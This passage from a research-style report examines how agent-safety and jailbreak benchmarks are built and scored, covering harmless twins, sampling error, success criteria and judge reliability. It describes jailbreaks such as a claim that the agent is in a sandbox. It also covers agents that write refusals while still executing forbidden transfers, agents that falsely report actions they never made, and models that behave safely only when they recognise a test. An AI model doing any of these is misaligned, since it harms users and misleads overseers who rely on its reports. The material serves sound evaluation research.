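Kumar and colleagues had a language model generate most of their websites and then adjusted the details by hand. The sites have only the features each task needs, so they are simpler than real ones. Another 23 behaviours need the real internet, and the researchers watched those runs so they could step in before an agent did irreversible harm. Results for these behaviours may be hard to reproduce because the web changes. *OS-Harm*, by Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025), instead builds on OSWorld, an existing environment for agents that operate a computer through its graphical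 interface.

Some models also run into technical problems with a suite. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to leave out about 16% of behaviours for Gemini models because Google's interface returned an error for functions that take no arguments. Llama 3.1 models often failed to write tool calls in the expected format, even with special instructions.

AgentHarm's default system message tells the agent to call all necessary tools and not to ask follow-up questions. Adding an instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 49% to 83%.

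### Varying the wording

AgentHarm has four versions of each of its 110 base tasks, for a total of 440 tasks. The prompt is either detailed or open-ended, and either includes or omits a hint about which function to call first.

Gupta and colleagues vary six factors:

`4 fields × 4 styles of request × 3 modes × 3 system messages × 2 wordings × 2 request types = 576 cells`

The modes are chat, tools with an ordinary prompt, and tools with jailbreak-style pressure. Each request is either harmful or benign. Each cell has four different prompts, for a total of 2,304.

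This design makes it easy to measure one factor while the others stay balanced. For example, every request appears under all three system messages, so a difference between the messages cannot come from one having easier requests. However, the design cannot isolate the effect of the tools, because the wording changes with them.

The bank transfer from the first section could fill one row of a suite like this. The prompts below are invented and summarized:

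| Mode | Harmful request | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Asks how to send $40,000 to an outside account without an approval ticket | Asks how to get an approval ticket for a $40,000 payment |
| Tools, ordinary prompt | Asks the assistant to make the transfer with the wire-transfer function and skip the ticket | Asks the assistant to make a transfer with the same function and gives a valid ticket number |
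| Tools, under pressure | Adds a false claim that the employee can override the rule | Adds that the supplier needs the money today |

Combining these six prompts with three system messages and two wordings gives 36 prompts. The full suite needs 64 such rows, one for each combination of field, style and batch of prompts.

A harmful tool request counts as successful if it triggers the forbidden-action rule from the first section, so its harmless twin has to supply a ticket number. Without one, a model trying to help might leave the field empty and trigger the rule. The rule would also miss a ticket number that the model made up. To catch that, the builder would need to check the number against a list of valid tickets.

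### What harmless twins reveal

A harmless twin is a benign task that resembles a harmful one. It helps detect over-refusal, when a model refuses requests it should help with. A model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful tasks, and Li and colleagues found that many agent benchmarks measure only safety.

In one AgentHarm pair, the harmful task is to build a website that sells illegal drugs, and the benign task is to build one that sells handmade crafts. Princeton HAL, a project that compares AI agents, describes these pairs on its *AgentHarm Benchmark* page as a test of both correct refusals and false positives. But the benign tasks are probably too easy to be a good test of over-refusal, because Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote them to avoid refusals and models almost never refused them. The factorial suite has the same weakness, since the five models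 tested on it refused at most 1% of benign chat requests.

A better test uses requests that look dangerous but clearly aren't. Beyer and colleagues give the example of asking how to stab a balloon to make it pop. They contrast this with asking for a phishing-style email to learn the warning signs, which could be an honest request or a jailbreak. In the bank example, an auditor might ask for a list of every transfer that went out without a ticket. This request mentions the same violation as the harmful one, but answering it helps the bank find the violation.

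Harmless twins also show whether a model can do the tasks. Without an attack, Llama 3.1 405B scored 4% on AgentHarm's harmful tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%. On the harmless twins they did not refuse, Llama scored 39% and Claude scored 82%. Llama's low score on harmful tasks therefore comes partly from poor tool use, while Claude's comes mostly from refusal.

Kumar and colleagues used their ten benign tasks only to check that an agent worked, and they left out the SeeAct agent framework because it could not complete all ten. Ten tasks are too few to measure over-refusal. Even if an agent refused none of them, its true over-refusal rate could be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

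Harmless controls can also reveal scoring errors. Cartagena and Teixeira include two legitimate requests in each field to measure how often their forbidden-action rules produce false positives.

### Setting the criterion, validating and releasing

Suites define success differently, so a score of 30% on one is not equivalent to 30% on another. AgentHarm gives partial credit for completing a harmful task, BrowserART counts an attempt as success, and the factorial suite flags forbidden tool calls.

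Builders must then check that the suite works as intended. Andriushchenko and colleagues read run logs from several models to see whether the scores were right. Small set-up details can matter as much as the prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable set-ups, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, the rate fell to 47%. A useful release therefore includes the code and settings along with the prompts.

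AgentHarm divides its 440 tasks into 44 for developing attacks and defences, 264 for public testing and 132 that remain private. Separate development tasks matter because a researcher who refines an attack on the test tasks will overstate how well it works elsewhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined their own jailbreak mainly on a single development task.

Researchers who later use a suite can undo some of this work by testing on only a subset of its prompts. Beyer and colleagues cite studies that used as few as 40 prompts from larger chat suites, and say that researchers often explain poorly, or not at all, how they chose the prompts.

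### Sampling error

The behaviours in a suite are a small sample of the harmful tasks that someone could have written. Another sample would give a somewhat different success rate. For n independent behaviours and a success rate p, an approximate 95% interval is:

`p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)`

With 100 behaviours and a 30% success rate, the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 percentage points either way, from 21% to 39%. Beyer and colleagues calculate an interval of similar width, 42% to 58%, for 75 successes on 150 prompts. Halving the width requires four times as many behaviours.

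If two models are tested on separate sets of 100 behaviours and both score near 30%, their scores need to differ by about 13 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing both models on the same suite lets researchers compare them behaviour by behaviour, so a smaller difference is usually enough.

The formula assumes that behaviours are independent, but rewordings of one behaviour are not. If a model refuses one version of a task, it will probably refuse the others too. When each behaviour has m versions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent items is:

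`n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)`

AgentHarm's public test set has 264 tasks, but these are four versions each of 66 base tasks. At a 30% success rate, the uncertainty depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between versions | Effective number of tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 264 | ± 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 106 | ± 8.7 points |
| 1 | 66 | ± 11.1 points |

Repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent, which makes results less precise than the number of runs suggests. Cartagena and Teixeira planned 13,608 jailbreak runs from only 42 scenarios. Each model has 756 runs under each system message, and the researchers calculate intervals as if every run were independent. For GPT-5.2, whose rate of forbidden calls was 69% under the neutral message, this method gives a margin of about 3 points either way. If every run of a scenario had the same outcome, the margin would be 14 points.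 The right figure is somewhere in between. Comparisons between system messages are more reliable than these margins suggest, because the same scenarios appear under each message.

Gupta and colleagues account for some of this dependence by resampling 128 groups of prompts to calculate uncertainty. Their conditioned divergence figures have intervals of up to 9 points either way. Judging by the number of groups, they seem to have kept the three system messages for each request together but treated each original request and its reworded version as independent. Grouping those as well would leave 64 groups and probably widen the intervals.

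### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again after a refusal. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

`1 − (1 − p)^K`

An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. The same attack could be reported as 5% or 64% effective, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts.

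The formula also assumes that every behaviour is equally easy to jailbreak. If the attack instead always works on 5% of behaviours and never on the rest, the success rate is 5% after one attempt per behaviour and still 5% after 20. Real models are probably somewhere between these extremes, so researchers have to measure the effect of repetition.

In AgentHarm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a jailbreak had an average score of 65% for a single attempt and 80% for the best of five. If each attempt at a task had an independent 65% chance of success, the best-of-five score would be above 99%. AgentHarm gives partial credit, so this calculation is only approximate, but the model evidently keeps failing some tasks, perhaps because it refuses them every time or can't finish them.

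The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna, an older open chat model. One rewrites the request over several rounds, and the other, DeepInception, wraps it in nested fiction. Rewriting led by 32 points when it could produce up to 25 responses and DeepInception only one. With at most five responses each, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the change in response limits may not fully explain the reversal.

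Another experiment tested Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one response per request, neither of two evaluators found a success. With 100 responses per request, the evaluator that looks for refusal phrases found at least one success for each of the 50 requests, and the other, a language model judge, did so for 25. Repetition therefore seems to expose some unsafe behaviour that a single test misses.

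However, it also gives the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, an evaluator that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would flag at least one response in 63% of sets of 100 safe responses. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent and unrelated text among the responses, so some apparent successes may be evaluator errors.

One recommendation is to give competing attacks the same number of responses. This is a reasonable minimum, though an attack that uses a second model to plan each attempt may still require much more compute.

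### Whether suites rank models alike

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. They measured agreement between the four model rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when they are random. They found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), so a model's rank on one benchmark did not help predict its rank on the others.

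The four benchmarks cover direct misuse, indirect prompt injection and goal misalignment, in which an agent pursues its goal in ways that break implicit rules. A model that is good at refusing malicious users could easily still follow instructions hidden in a web page, so the result doesn't mean the benchmarks are unreliable. It is a good reason not to treat any one score as a measure of agent safety in general, but it doesn't show whether two suites that measure the same kind of risk would agree.

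AgentHarm and BrowserART both measure direct misuse, and their builders tested five of the same models. The table shows average harm scores for AgentHarm and the share of behaviours attempted for BrowserART:

| Model | AgentHarm, plain requests | BrowserART, plain requests | AgentHarm, fixed jailbreak | BrowserART, human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 10% | 4% | 73% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14% | 11% | 46% | 40% |
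| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 22% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 25% | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 74% | 73% | 98% |

On plain requests, the models rank in almost the same order across the suites. Only the two Claude models swap places, and their AgentHarm scores are less than one point apart. The rank correlation is 0.9, which would be unlikely to occur by chance even with only five models.

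Under attack, the suites still agree on the order of the other four models but disagree about Llama, which has the lowest score on AgentHarm and the second-highest on BrowserART. This is probably because AgentHarm used one fixed jailbreak for every model, while people rewrote the BrowserART requests individually. Llama refused 92% of AgentHarm tasks with the fixed jailbreak, but that did not mean it could resist a person trying different wordings.

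Suites for direct misuse seem to give fairly consistent results about which models comply with plain requests, at least when the differences are large. This evidence is limited, since it covers only five models from 2024 and GPT-4o's scores are far from the others'. Rankings under attack depend much more on which attack is used.

### Ageing suites and leaked items

Suites become less informative as models improve. Mia and colleagues note that newer models tend to refuse plain harmful requests more often than the models on which researchers developed many attacks and defences. A defence may therefore appear to work when the model would have refused anyway. They recommend measuring how much a defence adds to the model's own refusals.

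A suite also stops distinguishing between models once they all score near zero. Zero successful attacks on 100 independent behaviours is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.6%. When Talokar and colleagues tested newer models on AgentHarm, none scored below 16 out of 100 on single prompts, so the suite had not reached this point.

Scores can also fall because test items have leaked into training data. AgentHarm's public files contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can use to find the files and remove them from their training data, but this works only if they search for it. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that memorising the tasks would not help a model much, because the scoring checks a series of actions. That is a good argument about completing the tasks, but a developer could still train a model to refuse these particular requests without making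 it safer on others.

Kumar and colleagues acted responsibly in giving their findings and data to the model developers before release, but this raises a similar concern because the developers can fix the specific behaviours in the suite.

AgentHarm's private tasks should help to detect leaks, because a model that had learned the public tasks would refuse them more often than the private ones. Four Claude models had refusal rates 12 to 19 percentage points higher on the public tasks, while GPT-4o showed no difference. All four Claude models were released before Andriushchenko and colleagues first posted AgentHarm in October 2024, so a leak cannot explain their results. The private set has only 33 base tasks, and the two sets probably differ in content. For a later model, researchers should therefore check whether the gap is larger than it was for these earlier ones.

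### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that a task is a test. Li and colleagues list agents that act safely only during evaluation as one of the risks of autonomous systems. Simulated tasks often contain clues, such as placeholder names, example email addresses and websites with only a few working buttons.

This could bias the results in either direction. A model might refuse more to look safe, or comply more because nothing real is at stake. BrowserART has some indirect evidence for the second. One of its attacks tells the agent that it is in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and can do anything. Adding this attack raised the cumulative number of behaviours attempted from 74 to 94 for GPT-4o, from 25 to 48 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 22 to 37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made almost no difference for Claude 3 Opus or Llama.

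The attack also gives explicit permission to misbehave and a second chance after a refusal, so the increase may not come from the agent's belief that the task is a test. A cleaner experiment would run the same behaviours with unchanged prompts in two equally isolated environments, only one of which has obvious signs of a test.

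## What counts as a successful jailbreak of an agent

Researchers use "success" to mean at least four things: the agent did not refuse, it attempted a prohibited action, it completed the task, or harm resulted. These are hard to tell apart in chat tests, where a harmful answer is both a failure to refuse and the completed task. Agents often meet some of these criteria but not others, so one set of transcripts can give several attack success rates, depending on the criterion used.

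### Four endings to one request

Suppose the bank employee asks the assistant to send $40,000 to an outside account in two payments of $20,000, neither with an approval ticket. The run could end in any of these ways:

- Late refusal: the assistant sends the first payment, then writes that it can't continue without a ticket.
- Refusal with calls: the assistant writes that it can't send money without a ticket, but the same turn contains both transfer calls, and both go through.
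- Blocked transfer: the assistant agrees and makes both calls, but the bank's software rejects them because the ticket fields are empty.
- False report: the assistant writes that it has sent the money, but it made no call.

| Transcript | Did not refuse | Attempted a prohibited action | Completed the task | Harm resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late refusal | No | Yes | No | Yes, $20,000 |
| Refusal with calls | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, $40,000 |
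| Blocked transfer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| False report | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Success rate** | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |

Counting runs without a refusal gives the same rate as counting runs that caused harm, but the two counts disagree about every transcript.

An agent's attempts at a harmful action are the best guide to the model's own behaviour, because completing the action also depends on skill. Singapore AISI (2026) warns that an agent that fails a task may falsely appear safe because it leaks nothing. That warning comes from tests run with its Korean counterpart, which involved no attackers. Whether harm follows also depends on the bank's software, and in a simulated test, harm means only that simulated records changed.

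False reports are a particular problem for automated services that attack agents to find weaknesses. *GreyZone* (2026) notes that such a service may receive only part of the record. A reply that seems to comply does not show that the action happened, and an action can have effects that the reply never mentions.

### Rules that check the tool calls

A forbidden-action rule would count every transcript above except the false report as a success. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 such rules, one for each tool, of four kinds:

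- Sensitive-data rules fire when a call switches on an option for protected data, such as a patient's health information.
- Authorisation rules include the approval-ticket check from the first section, which also fires on a phrase like "skip_approval".
- Data-leak rules fire when the text in a call contains or asks for private data, or when the call sends something to an unapproved outside recipient.
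- Keyword rules fire when an argument contains a term such as "evade", "bypass" or "contraindicated".

The rules take little compute and always give the same verdict on the same call, but they check form rather than meaning. A keyword rule would flag a medication plan that says "confirm that nothing here is contraindicated", and it might pass a harmful plan that says "get around" where the rule expects "bypass".

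These rules flag 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, or about 11 to 26 of each model's 768 harmless runs with tools available. The error rate is higher among runs with a tool call, because the rules can only flag those runs. If a model calls tools in 40% of harmless runs, an overall rate of 1.4% means that 3.5% of its runs with a tool call are flagged. Some of these flags may be correct, though, for example if a model requested protected data that a harmless task did not need.

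Hashemi Rad and colleagues use a simpler rule in TACT-Bench. They check only whether the agent called a tool on the task's forbidden list. This avoids errors in interpreting the call's arguments, but it works only if no legitimate part of the task needs the tool. It would not suit the bank, where a transfer is forbidden only if there is no ticket.

### Checks of the final state

Another approach is to compare the records at the end of a run with what they should contain. In the bank example, a check for any missing money would catch both the late refusal and the refusal with calls, but a check for exactly $40,000 in the outside account would miss the late refusal.

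TACT-Bench determines the correct result by running the approved actions on a fresh copy of the database. Most fields, such as the destination of a refund, must match that result exactly. If only free-text fields differ, GPT-4.1 judges whether they state the same facts, so even this check sometimes relies on a judge model.

State checks miss harm that leaves no lasting change. Reading a patient's file usually alters nothing in the database, and an agent could send a payment and then reverse it. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, therefore checks event records as well as the final state. Once it has verified harm, the finding stands even if the agent later refuses or repairs the damage. This rule is right for the late refusal because the first $20,000 is already gone when the agent refuses.

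A state check can also fail because the simulation is faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, and found that at least 5 of its 25 tools did not behave as their interfaces specified. The audit looks for faults such as a tool reporting success without changing the record. If the bank's transfer tool had this fault, a judge reading the transcript would find a theft that a state check would miss.

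### Judges and human readers

A refusal judge reads what the agent wrote and decides whether it declined. If the agent writes a refusal but makes the tool calls anyway, the judge still records a refusal, which would be badly misleading as a measure of safety. The refusal rate also depends on how the judge treats turns that contain a tool call and no text. *Before Retrieval Begins* keeps these turns in the total and counts them as containing no refusal. If a model responds to 100 harmful requests with 30 written refusals, 10 written answers and 60 tool calls without text, its refusal rate is 30% by this method. Excluding the 60 turns without text would raise the rate to 75%.

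*Before Retrieval Begins* also counts a reply as a refusal only if the model objects that the request is harmful, illegal or otherwise disallowed. It doesn't count replies such as "I have no tool for that", which probably inflated the chat refusal rates in the KU Leuven experiments.

A judge with a rubric receives more of the transcript and a guide to scoring it. *ANCHOR* (2026), which audits agents that work through a command line, gives its judge the request, the conversation and any files the agent created. The judge first answers yes or no on whether the agent refused, then rates from 0 to 100 how much the response would help the user do harm. A yes-or-no answer cannot fully describe a refusal that comes late in the task, and answering "yes" may lead the judge to give a lower harm score.

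Converting numerical ratings into a success rate also requires a cut-off. The harm judge in *Before Retrieval Begins* uses a scale of 1 to 5 and counts 3 or more as harmful. Raising the cut-off to 4 could lower the success rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

Judges may also accept an agent's claim that its action was safe or authorised. *X-AgentRed* (2026) does not count such claims as evidence. It gives two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the user's requests, the tool calls and the recorded state of the environment.

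Human readers can spot problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but they often disagree when judging agents. In Im (2026), *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two people labeled 120 customer-service runs and disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of them. They agreed in 84% of runs on whether the agent handled the task correctly, but in only 65% on whether it followed the policy. Agreement on the policy question rose to 74% after they met to narrow the definition.

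The narrower definition counts a run as compliant if its final state complies, even if the agent made mistakes and then corrected them. *V³AST-Bench* still counts harm as a violation when the agent later repairs it. Careful human readers using different definitions could therefore give opposite verdicts on a payment that the agent sent and then reversed.

### AgentHarm's two scores

AgentHarm reports a harm score and a refusal rate. Each behaviour has its own grading function, which runs several pass-or-fail checks and gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote most of the checks by hand.

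One behaviour asks the agent to find someone who forges passports and order one by email. The grading function checks whether the agent:

1. called all three functions the task needs;
2. called them in the right order;
3. sent the email to the correct address;
4. asked in the email for a passport for the named person.

Only the last check uses a language model, which receives just the text of the email. If the checks count equally, an agent that passes the other checks but writes an unrelated email scores 0.75. A harm score therefore measures progress through the task, which is not always proportional to harm. It can also understate success, because a fully successful run may fail an open-ended criterion.

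Andriushchenko and colleagues keep the judge's role this narrow because a model that grades a whole run may be biased or poorly calibrated, and text in the output could manipulate it. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the harm score as one judge's rating of the whole run, which does not match the original design. The difference matters when rescoring AgentHarm transcripts with another judge, because the hand-written checks stay the same.

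The refusal rate comes from a separate judge that reads every message from the agent and marks the run as refused if any contains a refusal. A run in which the agent refuses late would therefore count as refused but could still earn a harm score above zero.

Yildirim ran 176 AgentHarm tasks on newer models, first as plain requests and then with a simple jailbreak added. These are the results for four of them:

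| Model | Refused, plain | Refused, jailbreak | Harm score, plain | Harm score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 44.9% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| GPT 5-mini | 44.3% | 70.5% | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% | 94.9% | 10.2% | 4.3% |

The jailbreak worked on DeepSeek by both measures. On Gemini, refusals fell by 17 points but the harm score did not rise, so the jailbreak looks effective only if success is measured by refusals. Yildirim groups Gemini with DeepSeek as a model whose harm score rose sharply, but the figures don't support that.

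GPT 5-mini often neither refused nor did what the user wanted. It did not refuse 55.7% of the plain requests, but its average harm score on those runs was at most 29%, compared with about 75% on harmless tasks. It may have left out the harmful steps without saying so, or the refusal judge may have missed some refusals.

Haiku's plain result probably includes some late refusals. It refused all but 11.4% of requests, so the remaining runs would have had to average 89% to account for the whole harm score. It averaged only 64% on harmless tasks, which suggests that some of the score came from runs the judge marked as refused.

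### Evaluators compared on customer-service runs

Im scored the same runs with several evaluators. The runs come from tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In tau2-bench, an agent serves airline or shop customers under a written policy. The customers sometimes ask for things the policy forbids, but the tasks are not jailbreaks. Im drew the 120 runs that people labelled from 2,160 produced by two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

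The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a correct answer. A judge reads the transcript, with or without the policy document, and returns pass or fail. Im also wrote a "boundary evaluator", a simple rule that uses no language model. After a run ends, it checks whether the task called for a database change and whether the log records one.

The human readers confirmed 11 runs in which the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. In the main comparison, a GPT-4.1-mini judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. The two readers had independently agreed on 10 of the 11 before discussing their labels, so the result does not depend on how they settled their disagreements.

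Im then gave the judges complete transcripts and tried stronger models:

| Evaluator | Premature actions passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
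| Built-in scoring | 0 | 9 |

Sol is a much stronger model, but giving it the policy mostly made it stricter. It caught every premature action but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the readers considered entirely correct. The weaker judges were too lenient with or without the policy, and they were consistent. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a run twice, so scoring a run again is a poor way to check whether the verdict is right.

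The boundary evaluator's perfect result on premature actions is less impressive than it looks, because Im defines a premature action partly as a change the task did not call for, and the evaluator's rule flags every such change. A fairer test uses all 53 runs in which the readers thought the agent's decision to change or not change the database was wrong. Built-in scoring caught 40 of them, Sol without the policy caught 34, the boundary evaluator 24, and the GPT-4.1-mini judge between 6 and 9. In 25 of the 29 runs the boundary evaluator missed, the agent should have made a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

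Built-in scoring and the boundary evaluator also use the benchmark's answer key, which the judges don't have. A company monitoring a live agent has no such key unless someone specifies which requests should lead to a change.

No evaluator was good at judging whether the agent had followed the policy. After weighting the sample to represent all the runs, Im found that the four main evaluators matched the human labels 60% to 67% of the time, while answering "compliant" for every run would have matched 69%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a similar problem with R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise unsafe agent behaviour. Giving the same answer to every case matched the models' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

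The results are based on only 11 premature actions, and the two human readers were Im and a colleague from the same organisation. The results also may not apply to every kind of jailbreak. If a user openly asks an agent to order a forged passport, a judge can recognise the harm from the request alone. For the transfer without a ticket, the judge needs the bank's rule and has to check whether the agent followed it. This case is much closer to Im's tasks, and judges are probably least reliable on this second kind of jailbreak.

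### How the evidence changes the verdict

The same evaluator may reach a different verdict when given different evidence. Vaughan's (2026) blog post *REDAgentBench* describes the August 2026 benchmark of that name, which tested six models on 1,661 cases involving files, email, web browsing and banking. Fewer than half of the cases are attacks by the user. The rest tamper with the agent's software or the data it reads, so they are not jailbreaks in the usual sense.

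Checking the transcripts gave a harm rate 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower than checking the state of the environment. Vaughan suggests that an audit based on logs could miss one in nine violations, but this seems to treat percentage points as a share of violations. The average attack success rate was 65.7%. If the comparison used runs with a similar rate, reading transcripts alone missed 12% to 18% of the harm, or up to about one in six violations. The true share could be higher, because any false alarms in the transcript check would have offset some of the misses.

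The benchmark also gives an idea of how common refusals accompanied by tool calls might be. In 17.9% of confirmed harmful runs, the agent had stated the rule it went on to break. The share was 5.5% on a stricter measure that required the agent to acknowledge that the action was still prohibited. An evaluator that treats such statements as refusals would record these runs as safe.

In Im's main comparison, the judge received shortened versions of long transcripts, which affected 57 of the 120 labelled runs. Giving it the full text made almost no difference. Missing text did cause errors in a separate safeguard that checked the agent's planned changes before they went through, and that received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run it rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950 of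 a tool result.

A run should not be counted as safe because its evidence is missing. *V³AST-Bench* leaves the result unresolved when evidence cannot be collected, unless other evidence has established harm. A single success rate does not show how many runs are unresolved. If 30 of 100 attacks succeeded, 60 failed and 10 are unresolved, the true rate is between 30% and 40%, but counting the unresolved runs as safe would give 30%.

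## What an evaluator-shift comparison can show

Researchers can find out how much a result depends on its evaluator by scoring the saved transcripts again with a different evaluator. This is called an evaluator shift. The agent doesn't run a second time, so any change in the score must come from the scoring. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) study such shifts in automated scanners that test models for weaknesses, and treat the attack success rate as depending on both the evaluator and the model.

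### Similar checks that measure something else

Papers use several names for this comparison. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for embodied AI such as robots, calls it "judge sensitivity". *Membrane* (2026), which replayed 14,584 saved judge calls on a second model, calls it "judge invariance", and *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) calls it "judge robustness".

Different tests can also have similar names. The check on "robustness of LLM as a judge" in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) keeps the same judge model but rewords its instructions. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), one judge scores the same outputs three times, which measures only how repeatable its scores are. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct reference labels, and that consistency statistics cannot replace them.

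A judge's repeatability is still a useful baseline. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measures how often its largest judge repeats its verdict when it rereads the same transcripts, then compares smaller judges with the largest. If the largest judge changed its verdict in 4% of cases, a smaller judge that differed from it in 4% of cases could be an equally good choice.

Rerunning the agent is a different experiment from rescoring its existing runs, because a model may refuse on one run and comply on the next. If a new judge scores new runs, nobody can tell how much of the change in score came from the agent and how much from the judge.

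A similar problem arises when a provider updates a hosted judge model without changing its name. Scores from March and September may then come from different evaluators, and the effect of the update is unknown unless both versions have judged the same transcripts. Researchers can measure that effect by re-scoring a fixed set of old transcripts whenever they score new ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looks at the opposite case, in which the judge stays the same and the text changes. New attacks, models and categories of harm can produce text unlike the examples developers used to validate the judge, and its error rates may then change.

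A clean comparison also keeps the scoring instructions, the evidence and the cut-off the same. If a refusal judge replaces a forbidden-action rule, the definition of success changes too, and the two may disagree without either making a mistake. Small technical differences can also affect agreement. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a second judge re-graded stored answers to cybersecurity questions and agreed with the first on 99.6% of verdicts. Agreement was much weaker on one task, only because the first judge's raw outputs mixed up true-or-false answers with letters.

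### Level, ranking and difference

A result can survive a change of evaluator in three ways. The level transfers if each system's score stays about the same. The ranking transfers if the systems stay in the same order, and the difference transfers if the gap between two systems stays about the same size. Here is an invented example:

| | System A | System B | What transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluator | 30% | 40% | |
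| Nearly identical evaluator | 31% | 41% | Level, difference and ranking |
| Uniformly stricter evaluator | 15% | 25% | Difference and ranking |
| Unevenly stricter evaluator | 15% | 20% | Ranking only |

What must stay the same when the judge changes depends on the claim. A company that requires a jailbreak success rate below 5% before release needs the rate itself to hold. A customer choosing the safer of two models needs only the ranking to hold. Researchers measuring how much tools weaken refusal need the difference between the chat and agent rates to hold.

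*SkillForgeBench* (2026) shows how these can come apart. It scores agents on tasks with and without a "skill", a written specification of how to do the work. Two judges from different developers scored the same runs on 50 tasks:

| Completion score | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without skill, GPT-5.5 as judge | 78.4 | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| Without skill, Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 67.9 | 65.8 | 60.7 |
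| With skill, GPT-5.5 as judge | 82.2 | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| With skill, Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 78.0 | 73.4 | 66.2 |

The ranking stays the same when the judge changes, and *SkillForgeBench* concludes that its scoring is robust. That holds only for the ranking, and two unrelated rankings of three systems would match one time in six. The scores themselves fell by 4 to 11 points, and the differences between them changed too. The skill improved Opus's score by 3.8 points with GPT-5.5 as judge and by 10.1 with Sonnet, so the two results give quite different pictures of whether the skill is worth using.

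Rankings can also change when scores barely move. When *EmbodiSafety* replaced its GPT-5 judge, no score moved by more than 1.5 points. But three of the five models had been within 1.9 points of each other on one set of tasks, and with a Gemini judge the best of those three became the worst. If each score can move by 1.5 points, the gap between two systems can change by up to 3, so the ranking of systems with a smaller gap is not reliable.

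One measure may also hold up under a new judge when another from the same transcripts does not. Karumuri and colleagues re-scored computer-generated test conversations for seven collections of tools. The average score for correct tool use hardly changed, and the rank correlation between the judges was 0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For coherence, the average differed by about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation was 0.46. This wasn't a safety study, but it suggests that measures such as AgentHarm's harm score and refusal rate need separate checks.

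### How errors change the reported rate

A simple formula explains much of this. It uses the true success rate, the share of transcripts that meet the researchers' definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this definition is separate from the judge, which applies it imperfectly.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true successes that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Every flagged transcript is one or the other, so we can add them up:

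`reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate`

When a judge misses successful jailbreaks, the reported success rate falls, and when it counts failed attempts as successes, the rate rises. If successes are rare, there are few to miss and many failures to misjudge, so an imperfect judge tends to report too high a rate. If successes are common, it tends to report too low a rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, which overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it.

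Now suppose that a judge has the same two error rates for systems A and B. Subtracting one reported rate from the other gives:

`difference in reported rates = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × difference in true rates`

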